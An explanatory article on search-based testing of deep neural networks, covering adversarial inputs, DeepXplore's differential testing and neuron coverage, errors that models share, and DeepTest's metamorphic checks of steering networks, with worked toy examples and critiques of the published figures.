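# Search-based testing of deep neural networks and the errors it can miss

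## What does it mean to test a neural network by searching for its errors?

Search-based testing uses automatic methods to find inputs on which a trained neural network behaves wrongly. A program alters an existing input, runs the network on the result, and uses what it measures to choose the next alteration. It repeats this until it finds an error or runs out of time. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran such searches on image classifiers, malware detectors and networks that steer cars, and collected thousands of inputs that they counted as errors. A search that finds no errors is harder to interpret.

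### The network as a function

For testing, a neural network is a function whose constants are fixed. It takes in numbers, does a long but simple calculation, and outputs numbers. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the input is 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of the 28-by-28 image.

The calculation runs through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, then adds up the products and another constant, its bias. An activation function turns this sum into the neuron's activation. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged: $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with inputs 0 and 1. A neuron with weights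 4 and 1 gets the sum 1, so its activation is 1. A neighbouring neuron with weights 0 and −2 gets the sum −2, so its activation is 0.

Training sets a neural network's weights from example data, and testing begins afterwards, when the weights no longer change. The network therefore gives the same output for the same input every time, so anyone can reproduce an error from the input alone.

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. These scores help a search because they change gradually while the label stays the same. If the score for a wrong class is approaching the score for the right one, a search can measure that long before the label changes.

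A search can use the gradient to decide how to change an input. For a chosen output and a given input, the gradient gives how fast the output would change if each input number rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. Training uses nearly the same calculation, but it varies the weights instead of the input. The calculation is also fast. For VGG-16, a large image classifier of the time, Pei and colleagues put one prediction plus its gradient at about 120 milliseconds on a single graphics card, compared with up to seven days for training.

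### Adversarial inputs, and why test accuracy does not reveal them

The best-known product of such a search, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image classifier, GoogLeNet, and moved every value in the picture up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon. To a person nothing has changed. The gradient supplied the direction of each tiny move:

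$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training minimizes, $\theta$ the weights, $x$ the picture, $y$ its correct label and $\epsilon$ the step size. Each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change can cause an error. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If each input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction that pushes the sum toward the error, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at $\epsilon = 0.007$ the sum shifts by roughly a thousand times the average weight, though no single value has visibly changed.

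An adversarial input is one that a network handled correctly until someone changed it in a way that should not matter, and that the network now gets wrong. This problem remains unsolved. One network examined in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) labels 94.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may alter each value by up to 8/255. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that even without an attacker, six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta were generally unstable under everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes.

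The same network can score 94.78% on one evaluation and 0% on another. The usual evaluation holds back some labelled examples during training and counts how many the classifier gets right, so it weights each kind of error by how often it occurs. If a network fails on one input in a million, a test set of 10,000 will miss the failure 99 times in 100. Adversarial inputs are even rarer, since almost nobody produces them by accident.

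Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on an artificial task: telling whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. They then ran a gradient search that stayed on the spheres, so that every point it tried was a valid input, and it found errors. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Photographs may differ from this simple task in important ways, but the result shows that even a random test of millions of points can miss errors that a search finds.

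### The task and its four parts

Testing a neural network by searching for its errors means looking for an input $x$ in a set $X$ for which a property $P$ fails, where $P$ is a statement that should hold for every input in $X$. Such an $x$ is called a counterexample. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write $P$ as the condition that the network's output $f(x)$ lies in a permitted set $Y$.

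Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, takes a scanned 7 and lets $X$ contain every image whose pixels each differ from the scan by at most 0.1. The property is that every image in $X$ gets the same label as the scan. He describes this as a property about brightness, but uniformly brighter and darker copies form only one line through $X$. The rest are speckled variants in which some pixels are brighter and others darker. Even a much smaller set is too large to check image by image. If each of the 784 pixels either keeps its value or rises by one grey level out of 255, there are $2^{784}$ possible images, a number with 237 digits.

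Properties need not be about small changes. Albarghouthi also discusses a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions by scoring each manoeuvre and recommending the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and one's own is fast. Nobody can write down the property one would really like, such as "recognises cats correctly", so every $P$ captures only part of it. Albarghouthi, like some others, thinks that choosing good properties is harder than checking them.

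Any search for a counterexample has four parts: a space of inputs to search, a guide that picks the next input to try, an oracle that decides whether an output is wrong, and a stopping rule. All four fit into an example with two inputs. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) illustrates counterexamples with a network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and whose output $y$ should never be negative. Here is a network for that setting with a single ReLU neuron:

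$$y = 0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$$

The space is the unit square, and the oracle is the rule "wrong if $y < 0$". The guide is the gradient. At each step, the search moves each input by 0.05 in the direction that lowers $y$, and it stops at the first error or after 50 steps. The search also needs a seed, an existing input to start from, such as (0.80, 0.20). At that point the neuron is active, and $y$ falls when $x_1$ rises or $x_2$ drops.

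| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Neuron's activation | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The guided search finds a counterexample in three steps. Finding one by random sampling would take luck, because the counterexamples fill only a small triangle in one corner, 2% of the square. Twenty random points all miss it two times in three.

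If the search starts from (0.40, 0.40) instead, the neuron's sum is −0.5, so its activation is 0 and stays 0 when either input changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero in both directions, and the search stays at that point for 50 steps and reports no error. The same would happen from any starting point in seven eighths of the square.

Practical searches differ in each of these parts. The guide may be a gradient, random mutation, or a measure of how much of the network the tests have exercised. The oracle may be a human label, a second network whose disagreement signals a possible error, or a rule that steering should stay the same when the road is slightly darker.

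### What a find settles, and what an empty search reports

The small network outputs −0.10 on the input (0.95, 0.05), so $P$ fails. It doesn't matter how crude the search was or how many attempts it took, because anyone can check the counterexample by running the network once, without trusting the program that found it.

The check has to cover more than the arithmetic, because a search can also report false positives, which are inputs flagged as errors although the output is acceptable or the input is meaningless. If the scanned 7 is brightened until the page is blank, an oracle that still requires the label 7 will report an error even though there is no right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues had to consider this when they changed MNIST pixel values by as much as 0.25. They defended the change by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people read the altered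 digits without difficulty. Steering is harder to judge because many slightly different angles are all safe, so the oracle needs a tolerance. In *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, Pei, Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a tighter tolerance produces more false positives but misses fewer real errors.

A negative result means only that the search found no counterexample with the seeds, guide, oracle and budget it used. It is a false negative if a counterexample exists in $X$, the set the search was meant to cover. The run from (0.40, 0.40) gave a false negative because it never came near the bad corner. A search can also give one if it visits a counterexample but the oracle passes it. Errors outside $X$ do not count. For example, if a search is limited to changes of 0.1 per pixel, failing to find that the network misreads a tilted 7 is not a false negative.

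In the two-input example, we can tell that the negative is false by reading the formula. For a network with millions of weights, we can't tell a true negative from a false one this way, so careful authors limit what they claim. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated their spheres experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, but they noted that this did not imply there were none. Salvatore and colleagues treat a network's accuracy under attack as an upper bound on its real robustness, because someone may devise a stronger attack.

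### Where the approach came from

Much of this vocabulary is older than deep learning. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a reference guide to software engineering, defines testing as running a program on a finite set of cases from a domain that is usually infinite, so some possible inputs usually go untested. Programmers developed several ways to address this problem. Coverage tools record which lines or branches the tests have run, and so show which code remains untested. Fuzzers run a program on very large numbers of mutated inputs and watch for crashes. Search-based test generation treats the choice of inputs as an optimisation problem. For instance, to reach a branch that runs only when some variable equals 100, it scores each candidate input by how far the variable's value is from 100 and keeps the closer ones.

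Cohen's *The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing* (2019) traces that last idea to Miller and Spooner in 1976. Nobody took it further for another decade, but DaimlerChrysler was adopting it by the late 1990s, and its engineers later used it to test braking and parking systems. Neural networks suit the method unusually well because testers can compute a gradient to guide the search. Ordinary programs rarely offer a smooth measure of how close an input is to causing trouble, so testers have to invent one.

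The oracle is the harder part to carry over. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines this problem as the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. A crash is plainly an error, but when a network labels a picture of a panda "gibbon", the output is well formed, and only someone who already knows that the picture shows a panda can tell that the label is wrong.

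Code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, does not measure how well a neural network has been tested. Pei and colleagues explain its use in ordinary software with a program that misbehaves only when its input is the number 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has one chance in about 4.3 billion of being that number, but a coverage tool will at least show that one branch never ran. A network has no such branch, because every input passes through the same multiplications and additions, and a harmless input differs from a disastrous one only in the numbers. When Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code in every case. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that the tests activate above a chosen threshold. The same ten inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and 0.3%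 in the largest image classifier.

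## How does DeepXplore find inputs on which networks disagree?

DeepXplore combines neuron coverage with an oracle that needs no human labels. The tool runs several networks built for the same task on the same input and reports an error when their answers differ. If a picture has one right label and two networks label it differently, at least one of them must be wrong.

Software engineers call this differential testing, and by 2017 they had used it to find bugs in C compilers, Java virtual machines and PDF viewers. If the programs' outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. The same is true of networks, so a person still has to look at the picture to learn whether the network under test is at fault. Because the tool compares networks with each other instead of with a label, it can make changes that anyone would notice, such as darkening a whole street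 scene. Pei and colleagues counted this as an advantage over adversarial inputs, where somebody has to check the label again after a visible change.

### The search from one seed

The algorithm cycles through a pool of unlabelled seeds and treats each one as follows.

1. Take a seed $x$ to which all the networks give the same label $c$.
2. Pick one network $F_j$ at random. This is the dissenter, whose answer the search will try to change while the others keep theirs.
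3. Pick a neuron $n$ that no saved test has activated.
4. Calculate the gradient of the objective below with respect to $x$.
5. Adjust the gradient so that the next step makes only permitted changes.
6. Add $s$ times the gradient to $x$, where $s$ is the step size, and run all the networks on the result.
7. If the dissenter's label now differs from that of the others, save $x$, record the neurons that it activates, and go on to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 3.

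The objective adds up three things:

$$\mathrm{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence, between 0 and 1, that $x$ belongs to class $c$. The sum is high when the other networks still assign high confidence to the original label, and the term after it increases as the dissenting network's confidence in that label falls. A larger $\lambda_1$ gives the dissenting network more weight. The last term is the chosen neuron's output, weighted by $\lambda_2$. The method is called gradient ascent because the search follows the gradient to increase this objective.

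Pei and colleagues included the neuron term because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same fault in slightly different pictures. With plain ReLU neurons, though, the term's gradient is zero when a neuron is off, so it gives no direction for switching the neuron on. This happened in the failed run from (0.40, 0.40) in the earlier example.

The reference label $c$ comes from the networks' own predictions. If they all misclassify the seed, the search starts from a wrong label, and the network that comes to disagree may be the one that classifies the image correctly. The search would still have found an error, but in the other networks.

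The whole search ends when the saved tests have activated a chosen share of the neurons, regardless of how many errors remain.

### Two steps by hand

Two toy networks, each with two inputs, illustrate the arithmetic. Both answer "car" when their confidence in "car" is above 0.5, and "face" otherwise. Network A has a hidden neuron $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.4 + x_1 - x_2)$, and its confidence is $0.4 + 0.4h$. Network B's confidence is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2 + 0.2x_1 + 0.6x_2)$. At the seed (0.50, 0.50), both answer "car". In this example, B is the dissenter, $h$ is the neuron to activate, the activation threshold is 0.5, and $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and $s = 0.1$.

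If $x_1$ rises a little, A's confidence rises 0.4 times as much, B's rises 0.2 times as much, and $h$ rises as much as $x_1$. The objective's slope in $x_1$ is $0.4 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, and its slope in $x_2$ is $-0.4 - 0.6 - 0.1 = -1.1$. Multiplying each slope by the step size and adding the results to the input moves it to (0.53, 0.39). A second step works the same way.

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | A's confidence in "car" | B's confidence in "car" | $h$ |
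|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The second input changes most because the networks respond to it in opposite ways. After one step, $h$ exceeds its threshold, but both networks still classify the input as "car". After two steps, B classifies it as "face", and the search saves it. The calculation does not determine whether (0.56, 0.28) really is a car.

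### Which changes the search may make

Left alone, the gradient would change every pixel separately and might produce a picture that no camera could take. DeepXplore prevents this by editing the gradient before each step. For images, Pei and colleagues wrote three such rules:

- **Lighting.** All pixels get brighter or darker by the same amount. The average of the gradient decides which.
- **One rectangle.** Only the pixels inside a small rectangle may change, as if something were blocking part of the lens. The search may place it anywhere.
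- **Dirt.** Several tiny patches may get darker but never brighter.

These rules can cancel part of the objective. Suppose the two toy inputs are pixels and only their common brightness may change. The average of 0.3 and −1.1 is negative, so both pixels get darker. With steps of 0.1, B's confidence drops to 0.52 and then 0.44, and the search again succeeds on the second step. But $h$ depends on the difference between the pixels, so it stays at 0.40, and no number of steps would activate it.

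Malware needs different rules because a careless edit could break the program. The Android detectors take 545,333 yes-or-no features of an app as input. DeepXplore may only add features in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. It may not remove features or change the code, so a malicious app remains malicious, and a detector that now classifies it as benign is almost certainly wrong.

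### Counting neurons

Neuron coverage counts a neuron once its output exceeds the threshold $t$ for at least one test input. Pei and colleagues illustrate it with a sketch of a network with eight neurons. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so the coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. The formula that they print is slightly different:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T, x) = \frac{|\{n \mid \forall x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

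Here $T$ is the set of tests and $N$ the set of neurons. The symbol $\forall$ means "for all", so the formula, read literally, counts only the neurons that every test activates. DeepXplore later counts a neuron as covered if at least one input activates it, which calls for $\exists$, "there exists". The mistake doesn't show in the red car example because both readings give 5/8 when there is only one picture.

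With more pictures they come apart. Pei and colleagues counted the active neurons for 200 pairs of digit images in a network with 268 neurons. From their averages one can work out the coverage of a typical pair both ways:

| Pair of images | Active neurons per image | Active for both | Coverage, "at least one" | Coverage, "all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different digits | 83.6 | 45.9 | 45% | 17% |
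| Same digit | 84.1 | 74.2 | 35% | 28% |

Under the intended definition of coverage, two different digits cover more of the network than two examples of the same digit. The printed formula reverses this ranking, so repetitive tests would score higher. Each added test could only lower coverage or leave it unchanged, so a search meant to run until coverage reached a target would drift away from it.

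Coverage also depends on the choice of threshold. With each layer's outputs scaled from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of the three digit-recognition networks. Researchers have since disputed whether high coverage means that few errors remain.

### What the searches found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets. The smallest network was a digit classifier with 52 neurons, and the largest was an image classifier with 94,059. Each run started from 2,000 random seed inputs, and the image searches changed only the lighting.

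| Dataset | Task | Disagreements found, by network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Read handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet | Label photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Udacity driving | Steer from camera frames | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal | Detect malicious PDFs | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Drebin | Detect malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

DeepXplore found a driving network that correctly steers left on a bend but steers right, into the guardrail, when the same image is slightly darker. In another case, a network classified a malicious app as benign after the search added a few entries to the app's manifest, including permission to make phone calls.

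The number of disagreement-causing inputs found never exceeds the number of seeds, so each seed probably produced at most one. If so, between 39% and 100% of seeds produced one, depending on the network. For the PDF detector with 789 such inputs, about 1,200 seeds produced none, and nobody knows how many of those could have led to one.

DeepXplore reports that finding an input on which the networks disagree takes about one second on average on a laptop. That figure is fair for most of the datasets, but in the paper's timings the first disagreement between Android detectors took about 6 to 8 seconds.

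In *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020), Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues later ran DeepXplore's published code unchanged. On digits it succeeded for 62% to 83% of seeds, depending on the permitted change. On driving frames it succeeded for 93% with a single rectangle, 37% with lighting and 7% with specks of dirt. The lighting figure is far below the 86% to 97% in the original experiments. The gap may be due to different settings, since Pei and colleagues had tuned theirs to increase both coverage and the number of disagreements found.

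Matos Júnior and colleagues also built a simpler search, which changes one random pixel at a time and keeps the change if it improves a score that rewards disagreement and penalises distance from the seed. On the same digit and driving networks, it found a disagreement from every seed. A seed from which DeepXplore returned nothing could therefore still have a disagreement nearby. However, the simpler search could make changes that DeepXplore's rules forbid, so its success does not prove that DeepXplore missed any disagreement reachable under those rules.

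Pei and colleagues measured the neuron term's effect by running the digit search with and without it three times. In the first comparison, the term raised coverage only from 69.4% to 70.6%, and the number of inputs found that made the networks disagree fell from 871 to 776. The average difference between these inputs and their seeds, summed over all pixels, rose from 237.9 to 283.3. The other two comparisons showed changes in the same directions.

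The DeepXplore paper treats the greater distance between finds and their seeds as a sign that the finds are more varied. It accepts the lower count in exchange, since anyone can multiply finds by making tiny changes to an existing one. That point about the count seems right, but the measure doesn't compare finds with each other, and this search could only change brightness. Most of the added "diversity" must therefore be pictures that are brighter or darker than before.

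A search that stops at a coverage target can end early. On the digit networks, DeepXplore reached 100% coverage in about seven seconds from nine seeds, excluding the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. A tester who stopped there would have missed nearly all of the disagreements that DeepXplore found from 2,000 seeds, which numbered at least 827 for each of these networks.

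### Errors that all the networks share

If all the networks make the same error, DeepXplore cannot report it because their answers agree. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but did not find it a significant problem. They argue that most networks are built and trained independently, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

The networks DeepXplore compared were not very independent. The three digit-recognition networks came from one family of designs and were trained on the same 60,000 images. The three steering networks were variants of a single Nvidia design and also shared training data.

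Software engineers had examined this assumption decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to a University of Washington lecture, the result was that similar errors often arise in independently written versions. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail.

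The size of the blind spot follows from a short formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. Jana was also one of DeepXplore's authors. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

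$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2$$

where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1 - p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of model $i$'s errors, with an error counted as 1 and a correct answer as 0.

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of those claims, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If the weaker model shares every error of the better one, both are wrong on 5%, and disagreement exposes none of them. Even with a modest correlation of 0.28, both are wrong on 2.3%, and disagreement exposes only a little over half of the better model's errors.

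Gorbett and colleagues measured this on 15 models, using simple classifiers that take each model's internal activations as input. The classifiers disagreed on about two fifths of the inputs that the more accurate one got wrong. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed the rate of shared errors.

When there are more than two possible answers, differential testing can catch errors even where both models are wrong, provided they choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on a four-choice test, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so differential testing may become less effective as networks improve.

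Shared errors also affect majority voting, which Pei and colleagues used to automatically label the inputs they found. When they retrained digit networks on 100 of these inputs, accuracy rose 1 to 3 percentage points more than with random or adversarial inputs, so the majority was right often enough to help. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 language models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

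Image classifiers seem to have the same problem. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared sixteen of them with people and found that the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on MNIST in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial inputs made two networks disagree. When one network misclassified any of the other 9,982, the second network made the same error.

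Most of these figures come from ordinary inputs, whereas DeepXplore searches for inputs that make networks disagree, so the figures don't measure the share of errors it misses. But given these figures, shared errors are probably not rare. Disagreement is still used as an oracle, for example in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

### Two networks that are almost the same

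Differential testing also becomes harder when the networks are very similar. Pei and colleagues measured this by training variants of a small digit-recognition network and counting the steps DeepXplore needed to find an input on which each variant disagreed with the original, averaged over 100 seeds. They stopped a search if it had found no such input after 1,000 steps.

| What differs from the original | Size of the difference | Average steps to the first disagreement |
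|---|---|---|
| Filters per layer | 4 | 18.7 |
| Filters per layer | 1 | 69.6 |
| Training images | 10,000 | 256.9 |
| Training images | 100 | 616.1 |
| Training images | 1 | none found in 1,000 |
| Nothing (identical copy) | 0 | none found in 1,000 |

A filter is a group of neurons that responds to one pattern anywhere in the image. DeepXplore easily found inputs on which two networks disagreed even when they differed by only one filter, but it failed when their training sets differed by a single image.

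The last two rows show the same result, but possibly for different reasons. An identical copy can never disagree with the original, so no search could find a disagreement. Two networks trained on slightly different data almost certainly have slightly different weights, and there may be a thin band of inputs that they label differently. We can't tell from the timeout whether the search missed such a band or whether the band contains no picture that a change of lighting could reach.

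This difficulty matters in practice because developers often compress a network to fit it on a phone and need to know what the compression changed. *DiffChaser*, a later tool for finding these differences, starts from the observation that they are often hard to detect and missed by the original test set.

Pei and colleagues write that DeepXplore "cannot provide any guarantee" that a network satisfies a safety property. In the 2019 version of their paper, they attribute this to the local search, which follows the gradient from a seed and examines only the inputs along its path. They point to two stronger methods: formal verification, and trying every permitted change when there are few enough.

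If brightness changes in whole grey levels from 0 to 255, a picture has at most 510 uniformly brighter or darker copies. Running both networks on all of them would take fewer tries per seed than the 1,000 steps after which the search timed out, and would settle whether any of these lighting changes makes the networks disagree. Trying every possibility is impractical for larger sets of changes. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks choose the same top class throughout a flat-sided region of inputs is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

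## How does DeepTest look for steering errors in driving networks?

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) changes photographs of roads in ways that should not affect the steering, such as adding fog. It then checks whether a driving network still steers much as the human driver did. Because it tests one network without comparing it to a second, it can report errors that other networks share.

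Testers call a rule like this a metamorphic relation. It specifies how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For a program that adds two numbers, the result for $(a, b)$ should equal the result for $(a, 0)$ plus the result for $(b, 0)$. A tester can check this without knowing any of the sums. But a program that always returns 0 also passes, just as a network that always steers straight ahead would pass a check that its steering angle stays the same in any weather.

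### Nine ways to change a road picture

Seven of DeepTest's nine transformations are simple operations, which Tian and colleagues ran at ten settings each.

| Transformation | What it does | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adds the same number to every pixel | 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel by the same number | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Translation | Moves the picture along both axes | 10 to 100 pixels |
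| Scaling | Enlarges the picture | 1.5 to 6 times |
| Shear | Slants the picture sideways | Factor of 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Rotation | Turns the picture | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Blur | Smooths neighbouring pixels together | Four kinds of filter |

The other two, fog and rain, combine several Photoshop filters. Tian and colleagues concede that the results may not match real weather, where the size and angle of raindrops vary.

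Translation, scaling, shear and rotation move pixels. A shear with factor $s$, for example, moves the pixel at $(x, y)$ to $(x + sy,\ y)$, so at $s = 0.1$ a pixel 200 rows down moves 20 columns sideways. These four transformations imitate a different camera angle or objects that have moved, so it is less clear that the steering should stay the same. If the picture shifts sideways, the car seems to be elsewhere in its lane, and a good driver might steer back toward the middle. Tian and colleagues therefore expect the steering angle to stay the same only when these changes are small.

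### How the search stacks changes

DeepTest cannot try every combination of image changes because there are too many, so it uses a greedy search that doesn't rely on gradients. It keeps any image that raises neuron coverage and applies further changes to it.

1. Take the top picture from a stack, which at first holds the seeds.
2. Choose two transformations and a random setting for each. The first comes from a queue of transformations that have already worked on this picture, or is random if the queue is empty. The second is always random.
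3. Apply both and run the network on the result.
4. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier test has activated, save it as a test, put it on the stack and add both transformations to the queue. Otherwise, count a failure.
5. Go back to step 2 until the failures reach a limit, then to step 1.

Suppose that a toy network has ten neurons and that earlier tests have activated neurons 1 to 4. The search on one picture might begin like this:

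| Try | Changes | Active neurons | New neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blur, brightness | 1, 2, 4 | None | First failure |
| 2 | Rotation, contrast | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 5, 7 | Saved; both changes join the queue |
| 3 | Rotation (from the queue), shear | 2, 5, 8 | 8 | Saved; both changes join the queue |
| 4 | Contrast (from the queue), blur | 3, 5, 8 | None | Second failure |

When the failures reach the limit, the search takes the newest saved picture, here the one from try 3, and starts changing that one, so a picture can end up with many changes.

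The group's published code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, sets the limit at ten failures. Its script for one of the networks also differs from the description above. It applies the second transformation to the unchanged picture instead of to the result of the first, so each new picture has only one change from its parent.

The search doesn't use the steering angle. If a picture makes the network swerve but activates no new neuron, the search counts the try as a failure and discards the picture before the oracle can check it. This could have happened on try 1 or try 4 of the toy example.

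### How much coverage the search added

Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had been entered in a public contest to predict a human driver's steering angle from camera pictures. Rambo, which came second, merges three smaller networks that look at the differences between consecutive pictures. Chauffeur, which came third, uses one network to extract features from each picture and a second to predict the angle from the features of the last 100 pictures. The second network is an LSTM, a type that keeps a memory of earlier inputs. Epoch, which came sixth, is a single network.

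The team first applied every simple transformation at every setting to 100 seeds, which produced 7,000 pictures. They then ran the guided search from the same seeds.

| Network | Coverage from the seeds | With the 7,000 pictures | With guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, feature extractor | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first part | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second part | 30% | 58% | 70% |
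| Rambo, third part | 97% | 97% | 98% |

Guided search reached more neurons with far fewer images, using 254 for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. The highest neuron coverage, 98%, is weak evidence that the search helped, because the seed images alone had reached 97%. The paper describes the gain over the seeds as around 100%, but the five rows of results average about 75%.

These results do not include Chauffeur's LSTM, even though it produces the steering angle. Rotation, the most effective single transformation, raised the LSTM's number of active neurons by a median of only 0.39%, compared with 134% in the feature extractor.

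### Does coverage follow the steering?

Raising coverage helps find errors only if pictures that activate new neurons also tend to produce new behaviour. To test this, Tian and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a picture's coverage and the network's steering angle. This correlation is 1 if higher coverage always goes with a larger angle, −1 if it always goes with a smaller one, and near 0 if there is no such trend. It was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch.

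All three correlations are statistically significant, and the paper concludes that coverage can guide test generation. But with enough pictures, even a very weak correlation is significant. The squared correlations are a better measure of strength, and they show that coverage accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of steering angles for Chauffeur and Rambo, and 61% for Epoch. The team also compared coverage between left and right turns, for the whole networks and for their parts. Six of the eight differences were negligible, one was small and one was large.

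Correlation with the angle is also an odd test. Angles to one side are negative and angles to the other are positive, so it measures whether steering one way activates more neurons than steering the other. If a network used extra neurons on sharp bends in both directions, the correlation could be close to 0 even though coverage was closely related to how sharply the network steered. The weak results therefore don't rule out a link between coverage and steering, but the paper has strong evidence of one only for Epoch. None of these figures shows whether coverage is related to errors.

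### An oracle with a tolerance

The simplest metamorphic relation would require exactly the same angle before and after the change. Since steering needs some tolerance, DeepTest instead accepts the network's answer if

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's steering angle for the original picture $i$, and $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for that picture after transformation $t$. $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on unchanged pictures, and the tester chooses the tolerance $\lambda$. According to the paper, an angle of 1 stands for 25 degrees, the car's maximum.

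The rule uses the human driver's steering angle, so DeepTest, unlike DeepXplore, needs labelled seeds. These labels let DeepTest catch a network that always steers straight ahead, at least on the sharpest bends.

The tolerance depends on Chauffeur's error, which the paper doesn't report clearly. It gives the mean squared error as 0.06. If that figure is correct, then at $\lambda = 5$ the squared deviation may reach 0.30, which allows a deviation of 0.55, or about 14 degrees. A car that should turn 6 degrees left could turn 6 degrees right and still pass.

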